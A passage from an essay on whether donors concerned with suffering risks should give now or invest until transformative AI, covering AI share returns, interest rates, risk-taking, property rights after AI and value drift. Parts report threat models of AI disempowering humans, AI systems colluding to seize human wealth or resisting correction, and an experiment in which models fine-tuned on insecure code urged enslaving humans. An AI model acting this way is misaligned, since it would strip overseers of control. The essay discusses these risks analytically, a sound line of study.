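Here s₀ is these industries' share of the world's capital today, s₁ is their share after the transition, G is the growth in the real value of all capital, and d is the fraction of the later AI industry that today's shareholders still own. If G and d are both 1, a rise in share from 3% to 90% gives a return of 30 times. If all capital also more than triples in value, the return reaches 100 times. If G stays at 1 and today's shareholders keep only a third of the industry, the return drops to 10 times.

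Each term could be less favorable than hoped. A wider definition of AI that includes the big cloud companies might put s₀ at 10%, and then even complete dominance can't return more than ten times without growth in the total. Competition could pass most of the benefit to customers and leave s₁ small. The weakest term may be d. Chen (2026), in *Hedging the Singularity*, models a world in which much of the gain goes to founders, private shareholders and companies that don't exist yet, none of which ordinary investors can buy into. In his numerical example, a sudden leap in AI raises the dividends of publicly traded AI companies 3.2-fold. Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, chose his inputs for illustration, and AI agents wrote everything but the preface. He admits several errors, including an incorrect proposition on whether investors would block AI development, but that proposition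 doesn't affect share prices.

In May, two months before the podcast, OscarD told Dickens he expected 50 to 100% a year, partly because hedge funds that bet on AI had recently earned that much. Dickens replied that an investor can extrapolate from history, which gives a long-run return of about 5%, or can hold a specific view about what will do better, but then has to defend that view. Three to five years of very high returns aren't a sufficient defence, because everyone else can see them too. Shares that do unusually well over such a period have tended to lag the market afterwards, and funds that beat the market tend to fall back to average.

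This refutes the appeal to past returns but not the argument about AI's share of capital, which doesn't depend on them. Dickens accepts that AI shares may be a good investment, but asks why other investors haven't already bid up the price of anything likely to grow thirtyfold. MacAskill partly answers this in an earlier 80,000 Hours interview, arguing that people who trusted their own reasoning about Covid, solar power and AI earned far more than the market. But examples picked after the event leave out people who were just as confident in their reasoning and were wrong.

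Being right about a technology may not be enough to beat the market either. John Reckenthaler of Morningstar, an investment research firm, examined the returns of an investor who put everything into internet companies in 1999. Although the internet changed the world as enthusiasts predicted, that investor beat inflation but lagged the market unless the portfolio included Amazon, according to Monevator's *Weekend reading*.

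OscarD concedes that the AI hedge funds he has in mind are hard to get into unless you are very wealthy. A donor with $100,000 would probably have to buy public shares instead. MacAskill and Davidson think the case for waiting is much weaker for small donors.

### What market prices imply

If investors expected transformative AI soon, interest rates should show it. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, start from the reasons people save. Someone who expects to be much richer in ten years has little reason to save today and would sooner borrow. Someone who expects to be dead in ten years has no reason to save either. In both cases lenders demand more, so real interest rates rise. In simplified form,

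$$r \approx \rho + x + \eta g$$

where ρ is people's impatience, x is the yearly chance that AI makes money irrelevant by killing everyone or ending scarcity, and g is the expected growth of consumption. In this formula η describes ordinary households. If they had an η of 1 and came to expect growth of 10% a year where they now expect 2%, real rates would rise by about eight points.

When Chow and colleagues first made the argument, 30- to 50-year real rates were low, so they concluded that either transformative AI was probably decades away or markets were badly underestimating it. Inflation-protected bonds paid 2% in 2025, still far below what the theory predicts for an imminent transition. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) adds competition for wealth, because richer households will control more of the AI labour that replaces human workers.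 In that model, expecting transformative AI raises one-year rates to 10–16%, compared with about 3% otherwise.

Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects to this theory on the grounds that economic growth comes in different kinds. Philip Trammell's work on saving suggests why this could matter. A young saver in 1960 was saving partly for air conditioners and computers that she could not yet buy. If AI brings products worth waiting for, people who expect to be rich might keep saving, and interest rates might stay low even as the transition approaches.

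Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Pricing Transformative AI*, tracked US government bond yields around 15 releases of major AI models in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields fell by more than 0.12 percentage points on average, and the fall lasted at least 15 trading days. In their model, the average release led investors to lower their estimate of the yearly chance of doom or limitless abundance by about 0.13 percentage points, to expect slower growth, or both. With so few events, other news on the same dates could explain the fall, and the results for long-term bonds are statistically significant only if the release dates were as good as random. The study also ends before the acceleration of 2026, but it gives no sign that investors were coming to expect AI to transform the economy soon.

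MacAskill and Davidson's argument depends on markets being wrong about AI, and low interest rates are what we would see if they were. A donor who expects transformative AI by about 2030 already disagrees with bond investors, so she can't consistently cite their views against the 10-to-100-times claim. She could still be right about AI and wrong about AI shares. Andrews and Farboodi note that AI companies' shares can rise without much change in economic growth, since a company that replaces workers at slightly lower cost may be very profitable.

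Investors have already priced in large profits from AI. Bets on AI companies drove a 78% gain in US shares over three years, according to Bloomberg's *AI ‘Fatigue’ Leaves Investors Focused on S&P’s Other 493 Stocks* (2026). Dubach cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI could eventually bring in $9 trillion of revenue and add $35 trillion to the value of companies, of which share prices already include about $24 trillion. The remaining $11 trillion is far less than a tenfold gain. Someone who expects transformative AI will reply that $9 trillion is small compared with what the world pays for human labour, which is roughly half of its output of more than $100 trillion a year. The disagreement over returns is therefore mostly about how much of that work AI will take over and how much AI companies will be able to charge for it.

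Others think prices are already too high. The investor Ray Dalio put the euphoria at "about 80%" of its level before the crashes of 1929 and 2000, according to Fortune's *Ray Dalio says AI is in the early stages of a bubble* (2026). The investment firm GMO (2026) expected a severe fall in valuations at some point, though in January it did not yet see the usual signs of a market top. Prices alone can't settle the question, because any test of whether they are right also tests the model used to estimate the right price (*Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, 2026, citing the economist Eugene Fama).

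### When returns and need rise together

Most investors care only about how much money they will have. A donor also cares about what each dollar will do when she spends it, so the average of R times L matters more to her than the average of R:

$$E[R \times L] = E[R] \times E[L] + \mathrm{Cov}(R, L)$$

The covariance is positive if the reserve tends to be larger when money does more good. Choosing investments to achieve this is called mission hedging.

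Suppose there is a 30% chance that AI advances fast. A fund of AI shares would grow to 3.5 times its value if that happens and halve otherwise, for an average of 1.4 times. A mixed fund would grow to 1.4 times its value in either case. If a dollar for s-risk work does three times as much good when AI is fast, the AI fund does 56% more good on average than the mixed fund. If a dollar does only half as much good when AI is fast, because events move too quickly for charities to keep up, the AI fund does 26% less.

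A boom could mean that AI capabilities are racing ahead and safety work is urgent, or that AI is making people rich because it is under control, in which case the worst dangers lie in worlds where shares have fallen. Trammell doubts that anyone knows which is closer to the truth. One reader replied that a donor who expects upheaval without knowing its direction can still bet on volatility. She could buy options that pay out after a large move either way, though she would lose their cost if no such move came.

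The right hedge depends on what the money is for. A donor saving to buy malaria nets after the transition will need her reserve most if AI fails to end poverty, and AI shares might do badly in that case, which would make them the opposite of a hedge. AI shares may suit someone saving for farm animals better, since a boom that makes people richer could also expand factory farming. The case for s-risks is mixed. Fast AI progress would make the work urgent, but some of the most frightening scenarios involve conflict, and Baumann points out that risky investments would probably collapse in a major war. Governments also tend to seize or tax wealth in wartime.

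Mission hedging can also lower a donor's average return, because other investors want the same insurance. In Chen's model, ordinary workers buy AI shares to insure against losing their livelihoods to AI, which drives up the price. With a 1% yearly chance of a sudden AI leap, investors pay about twice as much for each dollar of AI dividends as for a dollar of other dividends.

### How much risk to take

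The economist Robert Merton worked out in 1969 how much of a portfolio should be in shares, given some simplifying assumptions:

$$\text{share of wealth in risky assets} = \frac{m - r}{\eta\,\sigma^2}$$

The numerator is the expected return on shares, m, minus the safe return, r. The formula does not include the donor's discount rate. As Dickens explains in *Should Patient Philanthropists Invest Differently?*, a philanthropist who plans to wait fifty years should spend more slowly than one who plans to wait five, but has no reason to take noticeably more risk.

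How much a donor should hold in shares also depends heavily on η. If shares return 6%, safe assets return 1% and volatility is 14%, then under the formula a donor with η = 1 should hold about two and a half times her wealth in shares, borrowing the difference. At η = 4.25 she should hold 60% in shares, roughly what ordinary savers do.

Many philanthropists have thought that their η is close to zero, because twice the money buys twice as many nets. Trammell argues that this is a mistake even for a small donor in a large field. If a billionaire whose ideal portfolio is 60% shares and 40% bonds divides his money among 1,000 managers, none of them should put everything into shares, because their gains and losses would all come at the same time. Donors to one cause are in a similar position. When markets boom, other donors have more to give and the poor may have more to spend, so each extra dollar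 does less. After a crash, each dollar does more, but the donors who took the most risk have the least left to give.

In 2022, crypto prices crashed, Meta lost most of its value, and the crypto exchange FTX, whose founder was one of the effective altruism movement's largest funders, collapsed. Money held in safe assets would have done an unusual amount of good afterwards, though a commenter noted that the US government bond market as a whole also lost about 13% that year. Only cash or very short-term bonds would have been safe.

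Trammell also rejects the idea that philanthropists can take more risk now because other donors will give later, as a young worker can when counting on a steady salary. Future gifts are less steady than a salary, since causes go in and out of fashion and much of the new money comes from technology founders, whose wealth rises and falls more than the market. The charity platform Manifund has made a related point about other donors who already hold AI shares. Trammell concludes that philanthropists should take about as much risk as large foundations do, with perhaps 70% in shares.

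A staff member at Open Philanthropy, the funder now called Coefficient Giving, thought this value of η was too high. Open Philanthropy's estimate for GiveWell's top charities was about 0.38, so a 10% increase in yearly spending lowers the value of an extra dollar by 3.8%. Returns diminish more slowly overall than in any one place, because a funder who has funded nets in the best region can move to the next, and later to other causes. The poorest people also depend little on stock markets from year to year. Subsistence farming provides about half the calories in rural Africa, and governments and foreign aid pay for much of the rest of what the poor receive. The staff member accepted that the link to stock markets could matter over several decades, but expected donors to spend most of their current money sooner.

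Trammell agreed that the variety of opportunities mattered more than he had first thought, but he still didn't think it clearly outweighed effective altruist donors' exposure to technology shares. The objection is also strongest for global health, a huge field with many similar opportunities. The Center for Reducing Suffering, by contrast, runs on less than the price of a typical house in many cities. A donor whose reserve grew thirtyfold could not give it thirty times as much with similar effect unless the field had grown in the meantime.

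Suppose a donor sees a 20% chance that MacAskill and Davidson are right and AI shares grow 30-fold in seven years, and otherwise expects the shares to lose 30%. Suppose also that safe bonds grow by 15% over the same period. The table gives each portfolio's growth multiple, first on average and then as a certainty equivalent.

| Portfolio | Average | η = 1 | η = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All safe bonds | 1.15 | 1.15 | 1.15 |
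| 10% AI shares | 1.69 | 1.43 | 1.29 |
| Half AI shares | 3.86 | 1.63 | 1.14 |
| All AI shares | 6.56 | 1.48 | 0.87 |

A 20% chance of a thirtyfold gain gives an average return above six, but no donor in the table should count on R = 6.56 in the break-even condition. A donor does best with about half her reserve in AI shares at η = 1, and about a ninth at η = 2. An η above 1 seems more likely for s-risk work, where a few small charities could soon run out of good uses for money, so a modest holding of AI shares alongside safe bonds makes more sense than putting the whole reserve into AI shares. A donor saving for nets has a lower η, but AI shares give her no mission hedge, so a broad share fund suits her better.

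## Whether money keeps its value and influence after transformative AI

High returns only help if the donor still owns her reserve after the AI transition and can use it well. Whoever keeps the accounts must still honor her legal claim to the money. The money must still buy what she needs, and those purchases must still affect how much suffering there is. She, or whoever runs the reserve by then, must also still want to reduce suffering.

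In the break-even condition, p covers the legal claim and the donor's aims, R covers purchasing power, and L covers the effect of her purchases. R already accounts for inflation, but official inflation figures track the prices of household goods. If AI made food and medicine almost free while computing power and political access became expensive, a reserve could grow enormously after adjustment for official inflation and still buy less s-risk work than before.

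It also matters whether the donor needs a fixed sum or a share of total wealth. Ten thousand doses of animal vaccine cost roughly the same however rich everyone else is. But a donor who wants a say in how humanity settles space has to outbid other people, so she loses influence if her reserve grows tenfold while theirs grow twentyfold.

### A world where capital matters more than labour

L Rudolf L (2024) argues in *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* that money will buy results better than it does now. Today talented people are scarce, hard to recognise and often care about things other than pay. Jeff Bezos's rocket company Blue Origin started two years before SpaceX and had more money for most of its history, yet SpaceX has been far more successful. Once AI can do the work, anyone with enough computing power can run a thousand copies of the best researcher. L Rudolf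 L also expects money to survive unless a single AI plans the whole economy, because many actors trading with each other need prices.

A year later, Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel's *Capital in the 22nd Century* examined who would end up owning such a world. They argue that capital has so far needed workers. A carpenter gains little from a third hammer, so when the rich accumulated more capital, its returns fell and wages rose. If robots replaced workers, this would no longer happen, and nearly all income would go to the owners of capital. In the United States, the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 for perfect equality to 1, is 0.42 for income, 0.75 for wealth and probably well over 0.9 for shares. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) explains the difference by noting that everyone has one brain to work with, but relatively few people own most of the capital,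 and fewer still own AI services.

According to Trammell and Patel, wealth then concentrates among those who start out richest, save most, take the right amount of risk and commit themselves to continuing. They expect foundations and charitable trusts that spend slowly to receive a growing share of all income. This is the most promising case for patient philanthropy, but it favours large foundations. Trammell and Patel advise people who want to catch up with the richest to take unusual investment risks, and warn that they will probably go bust.

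Trammell has since questioned the premise of full automation. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* points out that some goods, such as concerts by human musicians, require people even if robots can play just as well. If people spend much of their new wealth on such goods, workers will keep a larger share of income and savers will gain less.

For a donor who wants to relieve poverty, a saved dollar could do the most good in an unequal world. Poor countries have tended to grow faster than rich ones because imported machines and methods make their workers more productive. Trammell and Patel expect this catch-up growth to slow or end if machines can run without workers, so poverty could persist while the donor's shares rise sharply in value.

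Money's power to relieve global poverty might not last long. L Rudolf L calculates that American billionaires' wealth would have to double 16 times before a gift of 1% to people abroad came to $500,000 for every person on Earth. After ten doublings, the gift would come to about $7,800 each, or ten years' income for someone living on $2.15 a day. Ten doublings would take five years if their wealth doubled every six months. A reserve for global poverty would therefore do most of its good in the first few years, unless growth is slower than this or the rich give much less than 1%.

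### Extinction and the loss of human control

In an exchange with ScienceMon, Tristan Cook guessed that capital most likely won't be useful, because he thinks the most likely outcome is human extinction or loss of control to AI. He is less confident about the good outcomes, but suspects that most of them will also look little like business as usual.

If humans go extinct, every reserve becomes worthless. Suffering might continue, though, because the AI systems that replaced us might create minds that suffer, and a suffering-focused donor's money could do nothing about it.

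Humans could also lose control peacefully, with property law still in force. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* compares human investors to the landed aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. Aristocrats owned most of the capital and dominated politics, yet within one or two centuries they had become minor players. The new fortunes came from factories and railways rather than land. An aristocrat who spread his money across the existing economy would still have missed most of the growth, because it went to new firms that often needed little outside investment. Nobody could predict the gains well enough to charge for all of them, so much of the benefit went to others. If AI systems run the new firms and know more than their human investors, humans' share of wealth could shrink in the same way.

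One reader of the essay pointed out that the heirs of European nobility are still very rich on average. Another replied that most of the old landowning class no longer lives on rents. A third argued that the analogy fails if AI systems are reliably loyal, because the aristocrats would have kept their position if a matching share of the industrialists and workers had been devoted to enriching them.

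A donor can become better off in absolute terms while losing influence. An aristocrat whose land kept its value could buy more cloth and better medicine than his grandfather, but he no longer ran the country. In a slow and peaceful transfer of power to AI, a reserve might therefore still pay for treating sick animals long after it could no longer buy influence over large decisions.

People also disagree about whether the law would hold at all. Commenting on Trammell and Patel's essay, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky compared showing a legal title to a superintelligence with waving a crayon note at the sea. Guive Assadi, who works for a company that sells training environments to AI developers, is more optimistic. In an interview, *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (Filan, 2026), he discusses letting AI systems own property, which would give them a stake in the legal system that also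 protects human owners.

In *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that humans could still lose their wealth if AI systems can own property. Without property rights, AI systems would find it hard to do business, but with them they would end up with nearly all the capital. They might then agree among themselves to take what humans have left while respecting each other's claims. He notes that groups with a lot of wealth and little power have often had their wealth taken. Assadi's proposal seems most useful in the early years, while AI systems still gain from human courts and customers, which is when most donors would plan to spend.

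### One actor in control

AI could also help a government, a company or a small group gain control. David Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that Western states have treated their citizens well for two or three centuries because they needed them, and that freedom and private property were the best way to achieve growth. L Rudolf L makes the same argument and adds that a robot army lets a ruler act without many soldiers' consent.

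People would then keep their property only as long as the ruler found it convenient. Mowshowitz expects most small groups in this position to share some of their wealth but keep their power. So a donor might still have usable money, but she could spend it only on things the ruler tolerated. She could perhaps pay for painkillers, but probably not for a campaign against the ruler's own farms or laboratories. Her standing with the people in charge could easily matter more than her savings.

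### Abundance with and without redistribution

In L Rudolf L's best case, the world resembles a much richer and more unequal Norway, with AI in place of oil and a high standard of living for everyone. Money saved for malaria nets would then be almost useless, but money saved for farmed animals could remain mostly useful. The very rich would also still have a great deal to decide. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* discusses a possible future in which a few immortal trillionaires control most of the resources humanity could ever reach in space.

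Mowshowitz expects that if people keep democratic control while inequality becomes extreme, they will tax or confiscate the largest fortunes. Trammell and Patel think redistribution should become easier in one respect, because governments would no longer need to let people keep their earnings as an incentive to work hard.

L Rudolf L thinks large-scale redistribution is unlikely. He cites *The Great Leveler*, a history of inequality which concludes that only total war, violent revolution, state collapse and pandemics have ever reduced inequality by much. Owners could also avoid higher taxes by moving their capital abroad. Trammell and Patel imagine an investor with equal holdings in two countries, one of which raises its taxes. If she puts all her new investment in the other country, a return of 5% a year takes around a decade to give her twice as much there as in the country that raised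 taxes. At a return of 100%, it takes no more than a year.

Taxes on billionaires would not affect a reserve of $100,000, but another of Trammell and Patel's proposals might. They suggest that governments could stop fortunes from growing without limit by requiring rich people to spend a minimum share of their wealth every year, as American foundations already must. The minimum for foundations is 5%, which Trammell and Patel call nearly meaningless when returns are many times higher. To make the rule effective, a government would have to raise the minimum, and a foundation saving for a particular moment might have to spend its money before then.

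### War and seizure

Tobias Baumann pointed out in 2020 that governments in both world wars took wealth through taxes, printed money and forced loans that they never repaid. Printing money reduces the value of cash and ordinary bonds, while taxes and forced loans fall on anyone whose wealth the state can find. Inflation-protected bonds guard against inflation only if the issuing government honours them, and a government at war over AI might not. Trammell and Patel advise investors who fear a shock in one country to prefer capital that they can move, which helps against a tax but much less against a war that involves every country with a large AI industry.

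If the donor keeps some of her money, it might do an unusual amount of good in a ruined country with hungry people and few other donors, but she would have to get it there despite capital controls and broken banks.

### Adding the outcomes together

The numbers in the table are invented. For each outcome, they show how much good a dollar does after the transition, before any investment growth, compared with the same dollar spent on the same cause today. They already include the chance that someone takes the money. For simplicity, a dollar is assumed to do no good if humans lose control or a single actor gains control.

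| Outcome | Chance | Poor people | Farmed animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or human disempowerment | 25% | 0 | 0 |
| One actor in control | 15% | 0 | 0 |
| Abundance, property intact | 20% | 0 | 1 |
| Abundance, wide redistribution | 15% | 0 | 0.3 |
| Unequal world | 15% | 2 | 1 |
| War or seizure | 10% | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Average | | 0.35 | 0.42 |

On these numbers, the reserve must multiply by about 2.9 to justify delaying help for poor people, and by 2.4 to justify delaying help for animals. Seven years of ordinary share returns would multiply it by only 1.43.

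Most of the value for poor people comes from the unequal world. Suppose the donor lowers the chance of extinction and disempowerment to 5% and adds the other 20 percentage points to the unequal world. The required growth then falls to 1.3 times for poor people and 1.6 times for animals. Ordinary shares would grow enough for poor people but not quite enough for animals. Cook and Maresca, who gave ScienceMon opposite advice, could agree on every value in the table and still disagree about saving because they assign different chances to these two outcomes.

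### What a reserve could buy against s-risks

S-risk work doesn't fit in the table because it aims to change how the world develops after the transition. The suffering it tries to prevent may occur far in the future, under rules that people or AI systems set early on. A donor who saves for this work hopes to buy some influence over those rules.

Baumann raised the possibility that a compromise between the main powers, or a world government, would allocate power partly by wealth. Savers would then gain a say that they could not otherwise have. If the world's wealth is $500 trillion and its population is eight billion, average wealth is $62,500 per person. If influence were proportional to wealth, a donor with $100,000 would have 1.6 times the average person's influence, and a foundation with $1 billion would have 16,000 times as much. The donor's share would increase only if her reserve grew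 faster than the world's wealth.

The rule could also favour the rich more strongly than this. Maresca's model of competition for wealth represents this with a parameter λ. At λ = 1, a household that is 10% richer when transformative AI arrives gets 10% more AI labour. At higher values, the richest households gain more from extra wealth and the poorest gain less. If a political settlement worked like that, small donors would have little reason to save for it. They would have even less reason under a settlement that weighted people equally regardless of wealth, which Cook considers a real possibility if an aligned superintelligence acts on what humanity as a whole would want.

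Hardly anyone funds s-risk work today, so a donor's money also has far less competition now than it would after the transition, when almost all the world's wealth will still exist whether or not anyone planned to save it. But most owners of that wealth won't care much how their suppliers treat artificial minds, so a few savers who care a great deal could have more influence than their share of the wealth suggests.

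Such savers could make bargains. Suppose huge simulations cost 0.1% more to design so that nobody in them suffers, and the people who run them don't care either way. If a group of donors owned 1% of the world's wealth and everyone else's wealth went into such simulations, the group could cover the entire extra cost with about a tenth of its money. This would greatly reduce suffering, and the owners would lose nothing.

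Preventing suffering costs more when someone wants it to happen or wants to use it as a threat. If an AI system threatens to create suffering unless its demands are met, paying it off shows others that the threat works. A large reserve known to be for preventing suffering might even attract such threats.

A donor's savings might also be unnecessary. Robert Wiblin's podcast discusses Tom Davidson's idea that superintelligence could solve the free-rider problem for causes that many people care about a little. For example, a million people might each be willing to give $10 to prevent a cruelty that costs $5 million to stop. None of them could pay for it alone, and each would rather let the others pay. If AI systems could draw up and enforce an agreement under which everyone pays $5 or nobody does, they would all gain by signing. The reserve would then matter mainly for kinds of suffering that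 almost nobody else cares about, such as that of very unfamiliar minds.

Bargains of either kind are possible only while the rules for the future can still change. If the first powerful group or AI system fixes those rules permanently, money can't change them later, and it isn't needed if they already forbid vast suffering. L Rudolf L worries that society may become permanently static after AI replaces labour, and advises people against simply piling up money in the meantime. He thinks now is the time for ambitious work, because the future order is still unsettled. A donor who shares his worry can still save for a few years, but she has to spend the money before the rules are fixed.

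### Keeping the donor's aims

Value drift is the gradual loss or change of the aims for which someone set money aside. The donor may come to care less about suffering as she gets older, or marry someone who would rather spend the money on a bigger house. On the Forethought podcast, MacAskill and Davidson said this risk grows the longer the money is saved.

Even modest value drift can cancel the gain from investing. If a donor has a 3% chance each year of losing her commitment, she has a 19% chance of losing it within seven years. A cautious donor whose returns are worth 22% over that time would do slightly worse by waiting than by giving at once.

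A donor-advised fund only partly protects against a change in the donor's values, because she can still recommend grants to any charity that qualifies. If she stops caring about suffering, the money may go to an unrelated charity, such as an opera company.

MacAskill and Davidson discuss a stronger remedy, in which the donor irrevocably hands control of the money to an independent foundation with a binding constitution. This guards against drift in her values, but it also prevents her from correcting a mistake. She might learn in 2030, for example, that the work she meant to fund makes threats between AI systems more likely.

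Much depends on how she writes the charter. If it names "animals", the trustees may have to ignore artificial minds that suffer more. If it says only "reduce suffering", a later board can interpret it to mean almost anything. A sensible charter would set a broad aim, such as preventing intense suffering in any being that can feel, and leave the methods open. It could also set a date by which the trustees must spend the money, so they don't get used to running an institution.

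Trustees can also drift from the donor's aims, and governments can change the law. Trammell and Patel expect people to invest much more in ways of binding their heirs, but they note that one to two centuries ago most Western countries abolished the fee tail, which had kept estates within a family across generations. A charter protects the donor's aims only while courts enforce it, so it does not help if her legal claim fails.

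AI trustees might be easier to bind than human ones, since Trammell and Patel think AI systems may be able to commit to a policy much more easily. Manifund objects that a donor who waits until AI is even better, then gives it hundreds of billions of dollars to solve alignment, may just be letting AI take over. Whether she is depends on whether people can check that the AI shares her aims, and a donor who could already check that would have much less to fear from AI.

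A donor with $100,000 would find it expensive to set up her own foundation. She could instead give the money to an existing charity with the same aims and ask it to hold part in reserve. That removes the danger that she will change her mind, but makes her depend on the charity's board, which may have only a few members and could change completely within a few years.

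## When money has the most leverage over suffering risks

A donor who has settled on s-risk work still has to choose between funding it now and investing to fund more of it later. For a cautious investor, even modest value drift can cancel out investment growth, so her decision depends almost entirely on how much more a dollar will achieve later than now. In 2020 Tobias Baumann gave reasons to think this ratio is unusually high for s-risks.

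### Why s-risks seemed to favour waiting

Baumann claimed that people can usually do more to prevent a danger in the years or decades just before it arrives than long in advance. A philanthropist in 1925 who wanted to prevent nuclear war could hardly have known whom to fund, since nobody discovered fission until 1938.

Baumann argued that serious s-risks are further away than other catastrophes because they need mature technology, such as transformative AI. Nobody today can run billions of simulated minds or build factory farms on other planets, but nuclear weapons already exist, and an engineered pandemic might need only modest advances in biology. So a donor who fears human extinction may have to act soon, while one who fears vast suffering has time to build up money, people and knowledge until it is clearer how that suffering might come about. In 2020, Baumann also saw few urgent ways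 to reduce s-risks directly.

Baumann made several exceptions to the case for investing. If transformative AI comes soon, the present is a rare opportunity and investing makes little sense. Even if it doesn't, a harmful political or social trend could become fixed in the coming decades and cause an s-risk much later, or early events could push history down a path that is hard to leave. Baumann thought this possible but saw no clear pathway and no promising way to influence one. His candidate interventions were keeping malevolent people out of power, widening the circle of beings that people care about, and improving politics. He thought the best argument for spending now might be that so few other donors fund this work.

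### How far off s-risks look in late 2026

The median forecast on Metaculus for the first general AI system is now late 2030, so Baumann's exception for early AI applies to many donors who could have ignored it in 2020. Many s-risks would also follow transformative AI sooner than he assumed. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that AI able to replace human researchers would probably bring a century of technological progress in less than ten years. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while AI research effort grows about 25-fold, because the computing power available to run AI models grows about 2.5-fold a year and each unit of it does about ten times as much work as the year before. At ten times the ordinary pace of progress, a danger that would have come fifty years after transformative AI would come within five. Fields that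 need slow or expensive experiments would speed up less.

Some s-risks might arise at the same time as the extinction risks, or earlier. According to Mia Taylor's *Measurement Research Agenda*, the Center on Long-Term Risk, an s-risk research group, is mainly concerned with the deliberate creation of suffering during conflict between advanced AI systems. AI systems capable of that could probably also wipe out humanity. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect people to try to seize power with the help of AI before AI tries to seize it alone, because a takeover is easier when willing humans already hold some power. If those people are cruel, a takeover that leads to vast suffering could happen before the risk of extinction from AI peaks.

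Baumann's order of events fits factory farming in space better. Even in that case, the donor has to act before people make the decisions that lead to the suffering, and those decisions could come centuries before most of it happens.

Uncertainty about the date is a further reason to prepare for an early transition. Owen Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, assumes that when nobody knows how hard a problem is, the chance of solving it rises with the logarithm of the total work done on it. The value of an extra unit of work is then proportional to 1 divided by that total. An early deadline leaves less time for others to work on the problem, so each unit counts for more. He compares work aimed at AI coming soon (S) with work aimed at AI coming later (L):

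$$\frac{v(S)}{v(L)} = \frac{p(S)}{p(L)} \times \frac{n(S)}{n(L)} \times \frac{r(L)}{r(S)}$$

Here v is the value of extra work today, p is the probability of each case, n is how relevant today's work would be, and r is the total work the problem will have received by the deadline. Colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute gave median estimates of 0.22, 1.5 and 10 for the ratios on the right. These made work on the early case about 3.3 times as valuable, although they thought that case less than a quarter as likely. In another of his models, work done now attracts more work later, and work on the late case is about 1.5 times as valuable.

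Cotton-Barratt counted anything up to 2035 as "soon". The Metaculus forecast now puts about three quarters of the probability before the end of 2036. Replacing the odds of 0.22 with 3 to 1 favors the early case in both models, by 45 to 1 and 9 to 1. These ratios are much too precise, because the other estimates came from only five people in 2015, varied widely and concerned AI safety in general.

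Suppose the transition will come in either three years or fifteen, and s-risk organisations spend the same amount every year until then. They will have spent five times as much in the late case, so an extra dollar of equally relevant work does five times as much good in the early case. The early case therefore deserves as much weight as the late one even if its probability is only one in six.

### Which opportunities close first

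How long a donor can wait depends on the kind of work. The dates in the table are rough judgements that assume the transition begins at the end of 2030. They allow time for people to do the work and for someone in power to adopt the results.

| Work | Fund by | When the window closes | How well this is known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research on conflict between AI systems | 2028 | During the transition, when powerful AIs first make binding commitments | Theoretical arguments only |
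| Dispositions set in training | 2029 | Before the transition or early in it, when companies train the first AIs that people can't correct | Experiments on current models, which may not carry over |
| Law on the treatment of digital minds | 2027 for research, 2029 for campaigns | During the transition, once businesses depend on these minds | Mostly guesswork |
| Keeping power from malevolent people | 2028 | Before the transition for most posts | Terms of office are known, but such people are hard to identify |
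| Rules for space | 2027 | Before the transition for a treaty, during it for settlement | One forecast from 2025 |
| Wider moral concern | 2027 | During the transition if someone fixes values permanently, otherwise after it | Hardly at all |

If the transition begins in 2028, several of these dates have already passed, but if it begins in 2040, most of them come about a decade later.

**Conflict between AI systems.** Suppose two AI systems are bargaining over a resource, and each irreversibly commits to demanding 60% of it before seeing that the other has done the same. Anthony DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* describes ways to make such a clash less destructive without changing what either side demands. The two could agree in advance to honour the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. Or an AI could give its successor a surrogate goal, which the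 successor cares about slightly more than the original one. An enemy would then threaten the surrogate goal instead, and if the AI chose that goal well, carrying out the threat would not make anyone suffer.

DiGiovanni thinks surrogate goals may work only if the AI adopts them before making any other bargaining commitments. A sensible-sounding safety rule could also prevent an AI from adopting them. If developers forbid an AI to change its values without human approval, and a war then kills all humans, the AI can never adopt a surrogate goal. Developers could avoid this by adding an exception, but only if they think of it in time. DiGiovanni expects advanced AIs to use such methods by default, so the research helps only where an early mistake would otherwise have ruled them out.

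An AI that came out of training enjoying cruelty or wanting revenge could be worse than one that was indifferent to people. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Model Persona Research Agenda* covers how traits like spite and sadism arise. In one experiment that the group helped run, summarised in its *Research* list, researchers trained language models to write insecure code without telling the user. The models then gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects and claimed that humans should be enslaved. Some gave such misaligned answers up to half the time. The group also found that if the training examples include an instruction asking for the bad behaviour, the model shows much less of it once the instruction is removed.

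Companies train new models often, so they can correct a bad disposition in the next model until one becomes able to resist correction. Researchers can already study how training shapes character, so this is the best-understood row in the table. But Niels Warncke and colleagues concede in *A case for model persona research* that trying to encourage or suppress such traits at all may be misguided.

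**Digital minds.** MacAskill and Moorhouse expect companies to face opposite pressures, because customers will want assistants and companions that seem human, while owners will profit from AI that prefers servitude or denies having feelings, whether or not it has any. They compare the likely result to broiler chickens, which are bred for fast growth and have no say in it. Almost nobody has worked out what legal protection for digital minds would look like. It might include a right to permanently leave their circumstances, with a ban on restarting saved copies of minds that objected to being restarted.

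They recommend research before campaigning, partly because some rights for digital minds could make it easier for AI to take power from people. Later legislatures can correct a bad law, but reform gets harder as more businesses depend on the labour of digital minds.

**Malevolent people in power.** An American president elected in November 2028 will serve until January 2033, so that election may decide who governs when the transition begins. Manifund suggests elections as an obvious way to spend large sums now, though money in a donor-advised fund can't go to a campaign. Chief executives also tend to stay in their jobs for years. *What is malevolence?* warns that malevolent people can be hard to recognise, because their traits vary by degree and are compatible with moral convictions. A donor who funds opposition to particular people can therefore easily pick the wrong ones.

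General limits on power avoid this problem, and they are easiest to agree on while nobody knows who will win. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's resources to a 20% chance of controlling everything, but once one of them has won, it no longer has a reason to share.

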